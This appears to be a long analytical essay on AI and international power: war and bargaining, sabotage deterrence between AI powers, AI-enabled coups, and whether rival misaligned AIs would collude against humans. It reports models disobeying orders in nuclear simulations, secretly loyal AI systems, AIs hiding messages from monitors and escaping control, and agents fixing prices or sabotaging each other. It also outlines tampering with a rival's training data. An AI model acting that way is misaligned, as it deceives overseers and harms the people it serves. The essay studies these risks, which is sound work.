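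The models' advice was also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt included added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

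Better reasoning may not make AI models less likely to disobey orders in a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises 2025 tests of twelve models. Some models disobeyed their supervisors' orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning didn't reduce the risk of this.

None of these experiments can show how a future superintelligence would behave, but they give governments a reason not to assume that an AI will be cautious in an emergency because it is cautious in routine tests. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues point out that AI could still shape the assessments and options those humans see.

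### What could lower the risk

Better forecasting could reduce disagreements about who would win. Fearon knows of no clear case in which a government inferred from a rival's tough stance that the rival was stronger than expected. AI advisers might be better at making such inferences, but their forecasts would depend on data that each side wants to hide. Forecasting also wouldn't solve a commitment problem, since A and B in the example already agree on the odds, and B attacks because its forecast is right.

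AI could also make promises easier to check. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code and commands at a rival's data centre and report only whether the site was building a dangerous new model, whereas human inspectors might learn other secrets and pass them on. The idea is speculative, and some promises would remain hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* says there is currently no way to verify that an advanced military AI won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

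In the example, A would gain by breaking its promise of an equal split even if everyone could see it do so, so detection alone wouldn't stop it. Inspectors would help more by checking that A kept to a limit on its future strength. If A's later chance of winning were two-thirds instead of 90%, B could get up to 100 now and expect 33⅓% × 300 − 10 = 90 from a later war. The total of 190 is as much as B would get by fighting now. A would have a reason to accept a limit that kept its chance of winning at or below two-thirds, because the limit would avoid a war.

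Fearon draws a parallel with the old European balance of power, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains so that they would have less reason to attack it. Dividing up computing power, as the countries in Plan A do, could serve the same purpose. An AI that enforced such a deal would do more than one that only checked compliance.

War would destroy gains from trade, so larger gains give each side more to lose by fighting. If each side's loss from fighting in the first example rose from 10 to 30, the bargaining range would widen from 50–70 to 30–90.

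The same increase wouldn't stop the preventive war. B could expect 170 from fighting immediately, but only 100 from waiting. Higher costs make fighting less attractive today, but they also weaken B's threat to fight later, so A could offer B less then. B would prefer to wait only if war cost each side more than 100. Trade can therefore prevent many ordinary wars but still fail to prevent one caused by a sudden shift in power.

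### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Instead of going to war or waiting, B could damage A's AI project enough to stop A from getting ahead. If A expects this, it may not try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- Spying on AI developers.
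- Covert sabotage, such as having hackers or insiders tamper with training data or the model itself.
- Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
- Physical attacks on data centres.
- Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that this is already the default between the leading powers, because sabotaging a large AI project is easier than protecting it. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it. If the threat of sabotage worked, it would delay superintelligence and keep any state from gaining a monopoly. They call their overall plan the "Multipolar Strategy".

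*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual sabotage may be the default. It gives three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that states do sabotage dangerous programmes, though North Korea still got its bomb. But none of the targets was as strong as the United States, so the precedents are weak evidence about whether China and the United States could safely sabotage each other.

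Critics of deterrence by sabotage worry most about escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that it risks military conflict, and that covert methods may stop working as projects become better protected. States might then be able to threaten each other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. But the paper also argues that mutual deterrence has an advantage over an arms race, because it slows both sides down.

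Hendrycks and colleagues treat attacks on data centres as a last resort and think they would probably be unnecessary. To avoid such attacks, they want states to develop better cyberattacks, agree not to fortify their data centres, and make clear which actions would provoke which responses. They also propose building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

These replies reduce the danger but leave a commitment problem. A state that secretly fortified its project would gain the most if its rivals kept their promises. Hendrycks and colleagues say that covert sabotage is hard to detect because AI training is unpredictable, but that unpredictability could also lead a developer to mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

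*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says MAIM would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and could sabotage them. Nuclear deterrence mostly threatens punishment for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a government to decide, perhaps from incomplete intelligence, that an unfinished project is dangerous, and to act in time. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would also help states avoid attacking data centres that only serve ordinary customers. But a software breakthrough might require little new construction and leave inspectors with little to see.

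### War on the way to dominance, and war afterwards

Much of the danger described in this section comes from rapid advances in AI, which may lead a state to believe that it has to act now or accept whatever terms its rival later imposes. The risk is greatest when one side appears close to a decisive strategic advantage but doesn't have it yet, because its rivals can still hope to stop it.

In a settled multipolar world, the powers would expect to stay about equally strong, so they would have less reason to attack before a rival pulled ahead. They could still fight because they misjudged each other, because striking first gave an advantage, or because an accident escalated. A new invention could also bring back the fear of being left behind.

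A unipolar world would have no wars between poles, but one power would first have to become dominant. A fast, secret bid for dominance might succeed before anyone could resist. A slow, visible one would give rivals a reason and the time to attack. Dominance by agreement might avoid war, but the weaker states would have to trust promises that the dominant power could later break.

We therefore have to compare a risk concentrated in a short period with one that continues as long as there are several poles. Suppose a bid for dominance has a 20% chance of causing a major war, and no such war can happen after it succeeds. A settled multipolar world with a 0.5% risk of major war each year would reach the same total risk after about 45 years. If the annual risk were 0.05%, it would take almost 450 years. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well enough to say which path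 would be safer.

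## Which outcome puts power in fewer hands?

A bid for world dominance could succeed without a war and still leave a handful of people ruling everyone else. A world with several AI powers could concentrate power almost as much if a handful of people ruled each one. To compare the two outcomes, we need to know what stops small groups from taking over today, and whether it would still stop them after transformative AI.

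Power is already very unequal. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses "extreme" for a much worse situation, in which AI gives a small group enough power to severely disempower most people, and the new order entrenches itself.

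### Why rulers have needed other people

No ruler can police a country alone. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but gives only his own views, bases a September 2026 essay on this fact. Rulers have needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state, and taxpayers to fund it. Any of these people could refuse, so rulers had to bargain with them.

Ball thinks AI could end the state's need for its citizens' work and taxes. Autonomous weapons and robots could replace soldiers and police, software could do most of the officials' work, and the state could fund itself from the output of data centres instead of taxes on wages. Citizens might still vote, but a government that didn't need their cooperation would have much less reason to listen to them. Ball considers this kind of risk the most serious in the long run.

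A military coup shows how much a ruler depends on other people. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, describes how one usually unfolds. A senior general sends battalions to seize important buildings, threatens likely opponents and declares victory over the radio. When people see that nobody is resisting, they find the declaration more believable, and the general takes power. If enough soldiers stay in their barracks at the start, the declaration isn't believable and the general looks like a criminal.

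Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is about 12%. If AI reduced the number of commanders needed to two, the chance would be 81%. Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but if the coup needed fewer of them, fewer could stop it by refusing.

A company can rule a country if enough people will fight for it. Gautam Mukunda gives the example of the British East India Company in a Bloomberg column, summarised by the Bulgarian site Investor.bg. The company had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's, and its soldiers swore loyalty to the company instead of the Crown. It won the right to tax Bengal in 1765 and raised taxes during a famine that killed at least a million people. In the 1770s, almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons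 owned its shares or took its money. Britain took away its land and army only after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

That rebellion began among the company's own Indian soldiers. Machines loyal to the company wouldn't have mutinied.

### How a small group could take over

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways that AI could make a coup easier. Developers could build AI systems that openly obey one person. They could build systems that appear to obey the law but are secretly loyal to someone. Or a few officials or executives could keep the best AI to themselves and use its superhuman skill at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking.

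Different plotters would have different opportunities. The newsletter version of the report, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, suggests that a powerful head of state could push for military AI to put his orders above the law. A company insider might find it easier to plant a secret loyalty, because the army would be buying a system it hadn't built. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds that a hostile foreign government might gain the loyalty of another country's military AI.

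A head of state who already holds office legally can gradually remove the limits on that office without an armed takeover, which Davidson calls an executive coup. A president who ignores the courts still depends on human soldiers and civil servants, who might refuse to follow orders. If AI systems that always put the president first did those jobs instead, there would be no officials for the courts to appeal to.

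A small group could take over without a coup. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, described one possibility in an interview with 80,000 Hours, in which elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the most money or goods wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else hears and believes. This route may be harder to resist than a coup because soldiers and voters never face a clear moment when they have to choose a side.

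Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to prohibit such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside groups. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted system couldn't control everything. In Qureshi's summary of the interview, Hadshar also supports giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A court could then use it to examine what a president's AI was doing.

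These remedies need several good suppliers. *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI already seemed to dominate the AI business, though Google and Chinese developers might catch up.

AI could also make rulers more accountable. In *AI and democracy* (2026), Lionel Page imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own past statements. Most voters now lack the time and expertise to do this. But such checks restrain politicians only if they still lose something when voters disapprove, and Ball fears AI could change that.

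### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, so it excludes takeovers by misaligned AIs.

Most of the risk involves a head of government, and two routes contribute the most:

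- An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its rulers already face few checks at home, so the main obstacle is other countries. The autocracy would have to catch up with the leading AI developers, pull ahead, and then find a way around its rivals' nuclear weapons.
- The head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Here the obstacles are mostly domestic, such as courts, the legislature, rival companies and employees who might expose the plan. The partners help each other past the biggest ones. The politician gets the AI, and the company no longer has to fear the government.

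Routes through a company leader add up to only about 8%. According to nonplus, the main obstacle is the company's own government, which could notice the threat and step in. The East India Company is a partial exception. Britain had the means to stop it, but took about a century to do so because so many members of parliament were on the company's side.

Trying to block the first route could open the second. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, warns in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that AI could give autocracies new tools for surveillance and censorship. He wants the United States to stay ahead of China and use its lead for national security without concentrating too much power in companies and the state. These aims conflict, because a president who works closely with the leading AI company to keep that lead is also well placed to rule with that company.

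The 23% is one author's judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges and describes the figures as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates. A total like this is very sensitive to its parts. Suppose there were five independent routes with a 5% chance each. The chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The total chance would be about 10% if each route had a 2% chance, and about 41% if each had a 10% chance. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of a president conspiring with an AI company is 2%, 5% or 10%.

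The estimate also depends on the two assumptions. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that both are true would put the risk from these routes at about 9%, plus whatever risk remains if either is false.

The estimate also doesn't separate unipolar outcomes from multipolar ones. Ten dictators who each ruled one pole would count as fewer than 25 people, and so would a committee that ruled the world. But a president who seized power in one country would not control humanity's future unless that country dominated the others or equally small groups ruled them too.

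### Several poles can still have very few rulers

Suppose each pole has a 30% chance of coming under the control of a small group. In a unipolar world, there is then a 30% chance that a small group rules everyone. In a world with three equal poles and independent risks, there is a 66% chance that at least one pole comes under such control, but less than a 3% chance that all three do.

On average, 30% of humanity ends up ruled by a small group whether there is one AI power or three. Having three makes it more likely that at least one becomes a dictatorship, but much less likely that all of them do. If AI makes dictatorships permanent, this difference is very important, because a power that stayed free could still help the others.

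However, the risks are probably not independent. Three governments might buy AI with the same hidden flaw or copy each other's surveillance methods. The first pole to fall might also conquer the rest.

Rivalry could make each pole easier to capture. Forethought expects armed forces to be careful about weapons that act without human soldiers, but fears that competition will push them to adopt such weapons without adequate safeguards. If rivalry raised the risk of capture for each of the three poles from 30% to 70%, the chance that all three were captured would be about 34%, higher than the risk in the unipolar world. So extra poles protect people only if competition doesn't weaken the checks inside each pole too much.

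Rivalry also gives leaders a reason to demand emergency powers. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without asking Congress or the courts, partly because a Soviet missile attack might have left only minutes to respond. AI could shorten the time for decisions in many other areas of war, giving leaders the same argument for leaving those decisions to one person. In *AI 2040*, the plan to sabotage China puts America's merged AI projects under the president.

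In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety, describes two cases in which he thinks Americans gave up too much freedom in response to a real threat and realised it only afterwards. There were many Soviet spies in the United States when Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting communists, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed its mass surveillance.

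A world ruler would have no foreign rival to use as an excuse, but could point to rebels and terrorists instead. One of Barak's examples is of this kind.

Competition between companies doesn't automatically disperse power either. Mukunda argues that if no company monopolises AI, companies will compete for power with each other and with governments, which could intensify the struggle. AI companies and their executives backed different candidates in a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, and AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on it. Their money partly cancelled out, but a few very rich people still funded the race.

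### What rivals provide

Rivals can still provide outside checks, which Bostrom points out a bad singleton would lack. People can leave for another country, see that life is better elsewhere, or get help from abroad.

East Germany is an example of the first two. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, including many doctors and engineers, until the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. Most of those who stayed could watch West German television. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, thousands left that way, others demonstrated at home, and the regime collapsed within months.

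AI would weaken the first kind of protection. East Germany's rulers feared an exodus because they needed workers and taxpayers. A ruler whose machines did the work could let people leave, or even be glad to have fewer people to feed. Those who left would escape, but their leaving would put no pressure on the government. Other countries might also be less willing to take them in, since they would need fewer workers too.

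Comparison with other countries might survive better, because people can learn how others live even if they have no economic power. But the better censorship that Buchanan fears would make it harder for them to learn this, and a ruler who doesn't need public support can ignore the public's envy. Such a ruler would still care about falling behind rival powers in weapons and technology. That competition rewards strength, and a government with enough machines might be strong without treating its people well.

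Help from abroad may be the most durable protection, because it doesn't depend on what the ruler needs from the population. France sent money, ships and soldiers to the American colonists in their war against Britain. A foreign power could likewise supply an opposition movement with AI as good as its government's, which the movement couldn't build in secret.

Foreign helpers have their own motives, though. France backed the American revolutionaries because it wanted to weaken Britain, and its own people lived under an absolute monarchy. A modern helper might replace one small ruling group with another that owed it favours. Fear of such interference could also lead a government to watch its people more closely.

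These protections make a multipolar world less likely to end with a few people in control of everything, but they work only while at least one pole has rulers who answer to a wider public. If dictators ruled every pole, they could agree to send back each other's refugees and stay out of each other's affairs.

### The case for one power that can stop everyone

Ball doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible. He thinks the balance would also be wrong in a world where any malicious individual could easily harm millions of people.

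Bostrom develops this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We haven't drawn one yet, but if we do, we will have no way to uninvent it.

Bostrom's best-known example is about nuclear weapons. Building one takes a rare material and a large industrial effort, so only states have managed it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way to do it, such as passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Any large population includes a few people who want to kill as many others as they can, and cities might not survive if each of those people could destroy one.

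The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes within their borders, no world body can reliably stop states from harming each other, and people have many different motives, with a few people who would welcome the destruction.

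AI could produce something like a black ball by helping small groups design a virus. Suppose 1,000 groups were able to kill a large part of humanity, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of trying and succeeding in any year. The risk would be about 9.5% a year and about 63% over ten years. With only ten such groups, the ten-year risk would be about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a danger that seems negligible for any one group becomes intolerable when enough groups have the means.

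If the technology has already spread, the remaining protection is to stop attackers before they act. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officials intervene when it detects something suspicious. He presents this to show what protection might require, and he recognizes that a tyrant could use it. On this argument, concentrated power may be dangerous, but without it nearly everyone could die.

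This is the best reason to accept concentrated power, but it doesn't establish that a single dominant power is necessary. If ten governments each watched only their own territory, a virus released in the least careful country would still reach the others, and some governments might shelter a dangerous group that was useful against a rival. To prevent this, someone would need the power to overrule governments on this one matter, which is much less power than ruling the world.

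The argument also depends on defence remaining difficult. If AI helped people to detect new diseases and make vaccines within days, more groups could have dangerous knowledge without causing a catastrophe. Even if the world did need one enforcer, that wouldn't settle who should control it, because an enforcer that answered to billions of voters would be as able to stop a terrorist as one that answered to a committee.

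### The dangers of a single centre

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay linked to the Foresight Institute (a non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies), lists the dangers of a single dominant power. It accepts that dangerous weapons could spread in a world of many powers, but argues that people have paid too little attention to the risks of having only one.

The first risk is lock-in, in which a central power could permanently impose values that much of humanity rejects. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* raises the concern that fewer value systems would shape the future if a few people, or the citizens of one country, held most of the power. That would also leave less room for moral trade, in which people with different values each give way on what matters less to them. For example, someone who cares most about preserving wilderness on Earth could make a deal with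 someone who mainly wants to settle other planets, but only if both have some power to bargain with.

Lock-in can appeal to people who expect to choose the values. The Foresight essay reports an argument that the United States should use its lead to secure Enlightenment values worldwide before China catches up, but someone in Beijing could make the same argument for different values.

Stagnation is another danger. The essay cites institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, as bodies whose growing authority has held back progress. When one country's regulators are too cautious, results from other countries can show the benefits it is missing. A world regulator would have no other countries' results to compare with its own. An AI-run government might be better at noticing its own mistakes than a human committee, but only if the people or AIs in charge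 wanted to find them.

A single centre also means that one accident or successful hack could affect everyone, and it would be a tempting target for extortion. The essay recommends building systems out of isolated parts, each with only the authority it needs. Its example is seL4, a small piece of operating system software that kept autonomous systems secure against attackers in a test by the American defence research agency DARPA. Engineers could design a central enforcer this way, so that an attacker who broke into one part wouldn't gain control of the rest.

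The same weakness applies to deception by AIs. According to the essay, one organisation would probably spend less on testing its systems than many competing organisations would together. Many outside users have also found faults that developers' own tests missed. If a misaligned AI fooled the only organisation in charge, nobody else would have the power to correct it.

The most serious danger of concentrated power is the contest to control it. If one organisation holds ultimate power, the people inside it have a very strong reason to compete for the top position, and according to the essay, ruthless people would probably have an advantage. A good founder therefore offers limited reassurance. Even if each good leader had a 90% chance of being succeeded by another, the chance of ten good successions in a row would be about 35%. An AI ruler that never needed replacing would avoid this problem,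 but its initial values would have to be right.

The essay also claims that unipolar government has historically gone together with totalitarianism and even genocide. This can only be evidence about power within countries, since nobody has ever ruled the world. The existence of several world powers didn't prevent the totalitarian states of the twentieth century, but outsiders did help to end some of the worst. Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979. Both interventions were wars, and they came after enormous numbers of people had died.

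### Could a central power give its power away?

Some people hope that a trustworthy government, company or AI would take control during the dangerous period, make the world safe, and then share power widely. Barak doubts this would work. He thinks the belief that "good guys must win" encourages people to excuse whatever puts their own side in charge. Bloody revolutions often lead to authoritarian regimes, and he warns that centralised control may similarly fail to produce a decentralised future.

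Barak includes rule by a well-meaning AI in this warning. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has speculated that AIs might one day distribute resources to people according to what the AIs think worth rewarding. Barak thinks this looks much like a benevolent dictatorship. He attributes the success of the United States over 250 years to its checks and balances, since its presidents have not all been saints or geniuses. He doesn't want any company, government or AI to have a monopoly on intelligence.

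The commitment problem supports him. A group that takes control may sincerely promise to give it up later, but nobody could enforce that promise if the group's leaders changed their minds or were replaced by people who never made it.

There are some historical exceptions. After the Second World War, the United States and its allies had almost complete control over Japan and western Germany. They wrote or supervised new constitutions, held elections and handed back power within about a decade. So a central authority can create a freer system and leave. But these occupiers answered to voters at home and wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union, whereas a world ruler would face no outside checks.

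Barak's comparison with McCarthyism and mass surveillance is weaker because spies and terrorists posed real threats, but none could have killed a large part of humanity. If a small group could do that with AI, the same loss of privacy might be worth accepting. Barak's advice to study both the risks and how well the safeguards work still applies, but an attack that could happen only once leaves little chance to learn from experience.

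Barak also admits that the technology is moving toward concentrated power. In the 1970s, enthusiasts who distrusted IBM's expensive mainframes could put their hopes in small machines, and the personal computer proved them right. But AI has improved mainly by using more chips, data and electricity, which few organisations can afford. He worries that concentrated power could be the default, though he thinks people and legislators can still choose otherwise.

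Keeping humans in charge may require some central control. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak has since proposed that humans stay in charge by using aligned AIs to monitor the others and keep ahead of any misaligned ones. This would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and thezvi says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Thezvi thinks every plan for building superintelligence without handing control to AIs is either unstable or leads to something worse, and that the only real alternative to handing over control is not to build it.

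Enforcing a speed limit would require an authority that could stop the fastest company or country. If Barak is right, people would have to limit that authority before it was strong enough to refuse.

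## Would rival AIs protect humans or join against them?

Barak's proposal to have aligned AIs watch the others can work only if some AIs are aligned and the rest don't unite against them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans are more likely to find protectors if there are many AIs than if a single one dominates, and this is their main reason for preferring a multipolar outcome.

In one thought experiment, each new power-seeking AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is only a 10% chance that the winner shares those values. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will advocate for humans. People might also bargain with some of the rest, as small states gain influence by joining coalitions.

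### One AI in ten

Suppose twenty AIs of equal strength survive. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned, however the others turn out, the chance that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

But the AIs might not be independent. If all twenty developers use the same training method, and it either works for every AI or has a flaw that spoils every AI, the chance is only 10%, the same as with a single winner. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should put the chance at

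½ × 88% + ½ × 10% = 49%

There is some evidence that AIs fail in similar ways. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models from different companies make similar errors and are vulnerable to similar attacks. Copies of one model can also behave very similarly. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), thirty agents built on the same model began writing a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name.

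The 49% is still almost five times the chance of success with a single AI. However, it is the chance that at least one AI is aligned, and one might not be enough.

### How many allies would humans need?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say humanity could survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs were aligned, but they don't say how many that is. The number greatly affects the chance of survival, even if the twenty AIs are fully independent.

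| Aligned AIs needed, out of 20 | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | less than 0.001% |

Twenty AIs are therefore a better bet than one winner only if four aligned AIs are enough to keep humans safe. If it takes five, one winner is the better bet.

Having more AIs makes the result more certain, but not necessarily better. Out of 1,000 independent AIs, between 70 and 130 would almost certainly be aligned. Humans would almost certainly have enough allies if they needed 5% of the AIs, and too few if they needed 20%.

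The number of aligned AIs needed to protect humans depends mostly on whether protecting people is easier than killing them. In the lag-attack-defence model, a finished defence stops every attack, so one aligned AI might be able to protect everyone. If any AI could release a virus that nobody knew how to stop, even nineteen aligned AIs out of twenty might not be enough.

Counting AIs also assumes they are equally strong. If one misaligned AI had more computing power than the other nineteen combined, two or three aligned ones might not be able to restrain it. And an AI that is aligned with a dictator does not advocate for anyone else.

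### The case for a conspiracy

The other eighteen or so AIs in this example are misaligned. Some people hope to set them against each other. If their goals conflict with ours, they probably conflict with one another's too. Humans could have the AIs supervise each other and reward any that reported a plot.

The forum writer Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that this would fail. Superintelligent AIs would have several ways to cooperate that are closed to us:

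- Good reasoners tend to reach the same conclusions, so each AI could predict what the others would do by working out what it would do itself. If each could see that they would all gain from a conspiracy, they might all join it without exchanging a word. Humans reason too differently to take part.
- The AIs could agree to build a successor whose values were a weighted mixture of their own and hand their resources to it once humans were out of the way. People who hadn't solved the alignment problem couldn't check whether such a successor would serve them too. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* is an AI of this kind.
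- They could hide messages in ordinary text or computer code that only another superintelligence would notice.

Ruthenis thinks that something like this would probably happen, but that the argument doesn't depend on it. Powerful groups that hate each other often exploit weaker people together because they can negotiate with each other more easily than the weaker people can negotiate with them.

Ruthenis illustrates this with a story about a tribe whose land attracts two rival industrial nations. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two nations meet far more often than either meets the tribe, and they understand each other's hints. Soon both know about the scheme. The nation it was meant to trap makes its rival a better offer, and the two nations divide the land between them.

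Cotra expects armed forces to become dependent on AI, and warns that the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries could cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the AIs had different goals. This could happen if developers train the two countries' military AIs in similar ways and the training gives them reasons to escape human control. Neither government could safely switch off its own AI if it believed the other country's AI was still loyal and ready to attack.

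### Why the AIs might betray each other

Conspirators have to worry about what happens after they win. Suppose two AIs each get 5 out of a possible 100 by staying under human control, and could take the whole 100 by acting together. If they then split it equally, each gets 50. If they fight over it with even odds, at a cost of 10 each, each can still expect

50% × 100 − 10 = 40

Both results are far better than 5. Even if the AIs were certain to fight each other after succeeding, and would get nothing if they failed, they would gain by trying whenever the chance of success was above one in eight. So the fact that misaligned AIs would eventually turn on each other gives humans little protection.

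Humans are better protected if one of the AIs exposes the plot before it is carried out. Suppose two AIs plot to seize something worth 100 and split it equally, with a 50% chance of success. Joining is then worth 25 to each, so an AI would do better to expose the plot if humans offered it a reward of 30. But its partner could respond by offering it a 70% share, which would be worth 35. This is the counter-offer Ruthenis describes, and humans could outbid it only by giving up more and more. The AI would also have to believe that humans would keep their promise once the danger had passed.

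Larger conspiracies are harder to keep secret. If a plot needed twenty AIs, and each had an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance of it staying secret would be about 36%. With two AIs, as in Cotra's example, the chance would be about 90%. But twenty copies of one model might behave like a single conspirator, in which case the chance would be 95%.

An AI could also prefer to keep humans around because removing them would help its rivals more than itself. Wu (2022) argues in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* that AIs might therefore block each other's attempts to exterminate humanity. If there were only one AI, nobody could block such an attempt.

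Siam, now Thailand, survived the colonial period partly in this way. It lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave its central region independent as a buffer. But Siam had already given up land to France, and later gave up more to both powers. Rivals who protect a weaker party for their own reasons may leave it alive but much poorer, and they may stop protecting it if they find a way to divide what it has.

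A commenter on Ruthenis's essay also disputed the history, saying that the colonial powers mostly raced and fought each other while local peoples took one side or another. Ruthenis asked how often those peoples ended up better off. The commenter answered that results varied greatly, and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, probably in part because of the allies they chose.

The same commenter thought it unlikely that every AI would be completely misaligned. AIs that cared about humans to some extent could form a coalition around that shared concern. The fully misaligned AIs might then form an opposing coalition, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. This is a stronger reply than the hope of playing selfish AIs off against each other, but it still leaves open how many allies humans would have.

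Another participant thought that engineers could prevent conspiracies by giving an AI one short task at a time, such as checking a patient's treatment for the next five minutes, and erasing its memory of the task afterwards. The AI wouldn't know who had sent the request or whether anyone was watching. This might work in a hospital, but an AI that runs an army or a company has to remember what its rivals have done.

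### Do today's AIs cooperate without trust?

Ruthenis's claim that AIs could cooperate because they reason alike is partly testable. Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In single-round games where the models knew nothing about the other player, all except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time.

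The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own score, with little about the other player's welfare. Similarity between players can make cooperation the better choice even for a player that cares only about its own score. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Let *s* be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as you, and assume that it defects otherwise. Cooperating then earns you 3*s* points on average. Defecting earns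 you 1, because the other player defects either way. Cooperating therefore gives you a higher average score if *s* is above one-third.

This reasoning, which philosophers call evidential decision theory, is controversial because your choice doesn't cause the other player's. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about, the right choice is to defect even against a perfect copy. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason this way. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic found that more capable models tend to be more favourable to the evidential view.

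These results support part of Ruthenis's argument, since most of the models cooperated without loyalty or communication. They cooperated more consistently when they read the other player's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves than when they were given a similarity score, and they tended to judge it as high. But Gemini and Claude also responded to random scores, so AIs might cooperate because of a similarity that isn't real. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players, which is a problem for a conspiracy of many AIs.

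Similarity among AIs therefore threatens humans in two ways. If all AIs share a flaw, people are less likely to have any aligned advocates, and the misaligned AIs may cooperate more easily. A world with AIs of many different designs would be safer in both respects, provided people could align enough of them.

### What happens when their goals conflict?

AI agents both colluded and came into conflict in Anthropic's experiments. In one experiment, three to eight agents sold the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Customers, who had no part in the collusion, would have paid more.

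In another experiment, Anthropic had three copies of the same model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know about each other at first. With every model tested, each copy soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing it, and the copies began to sabotage each other's work.

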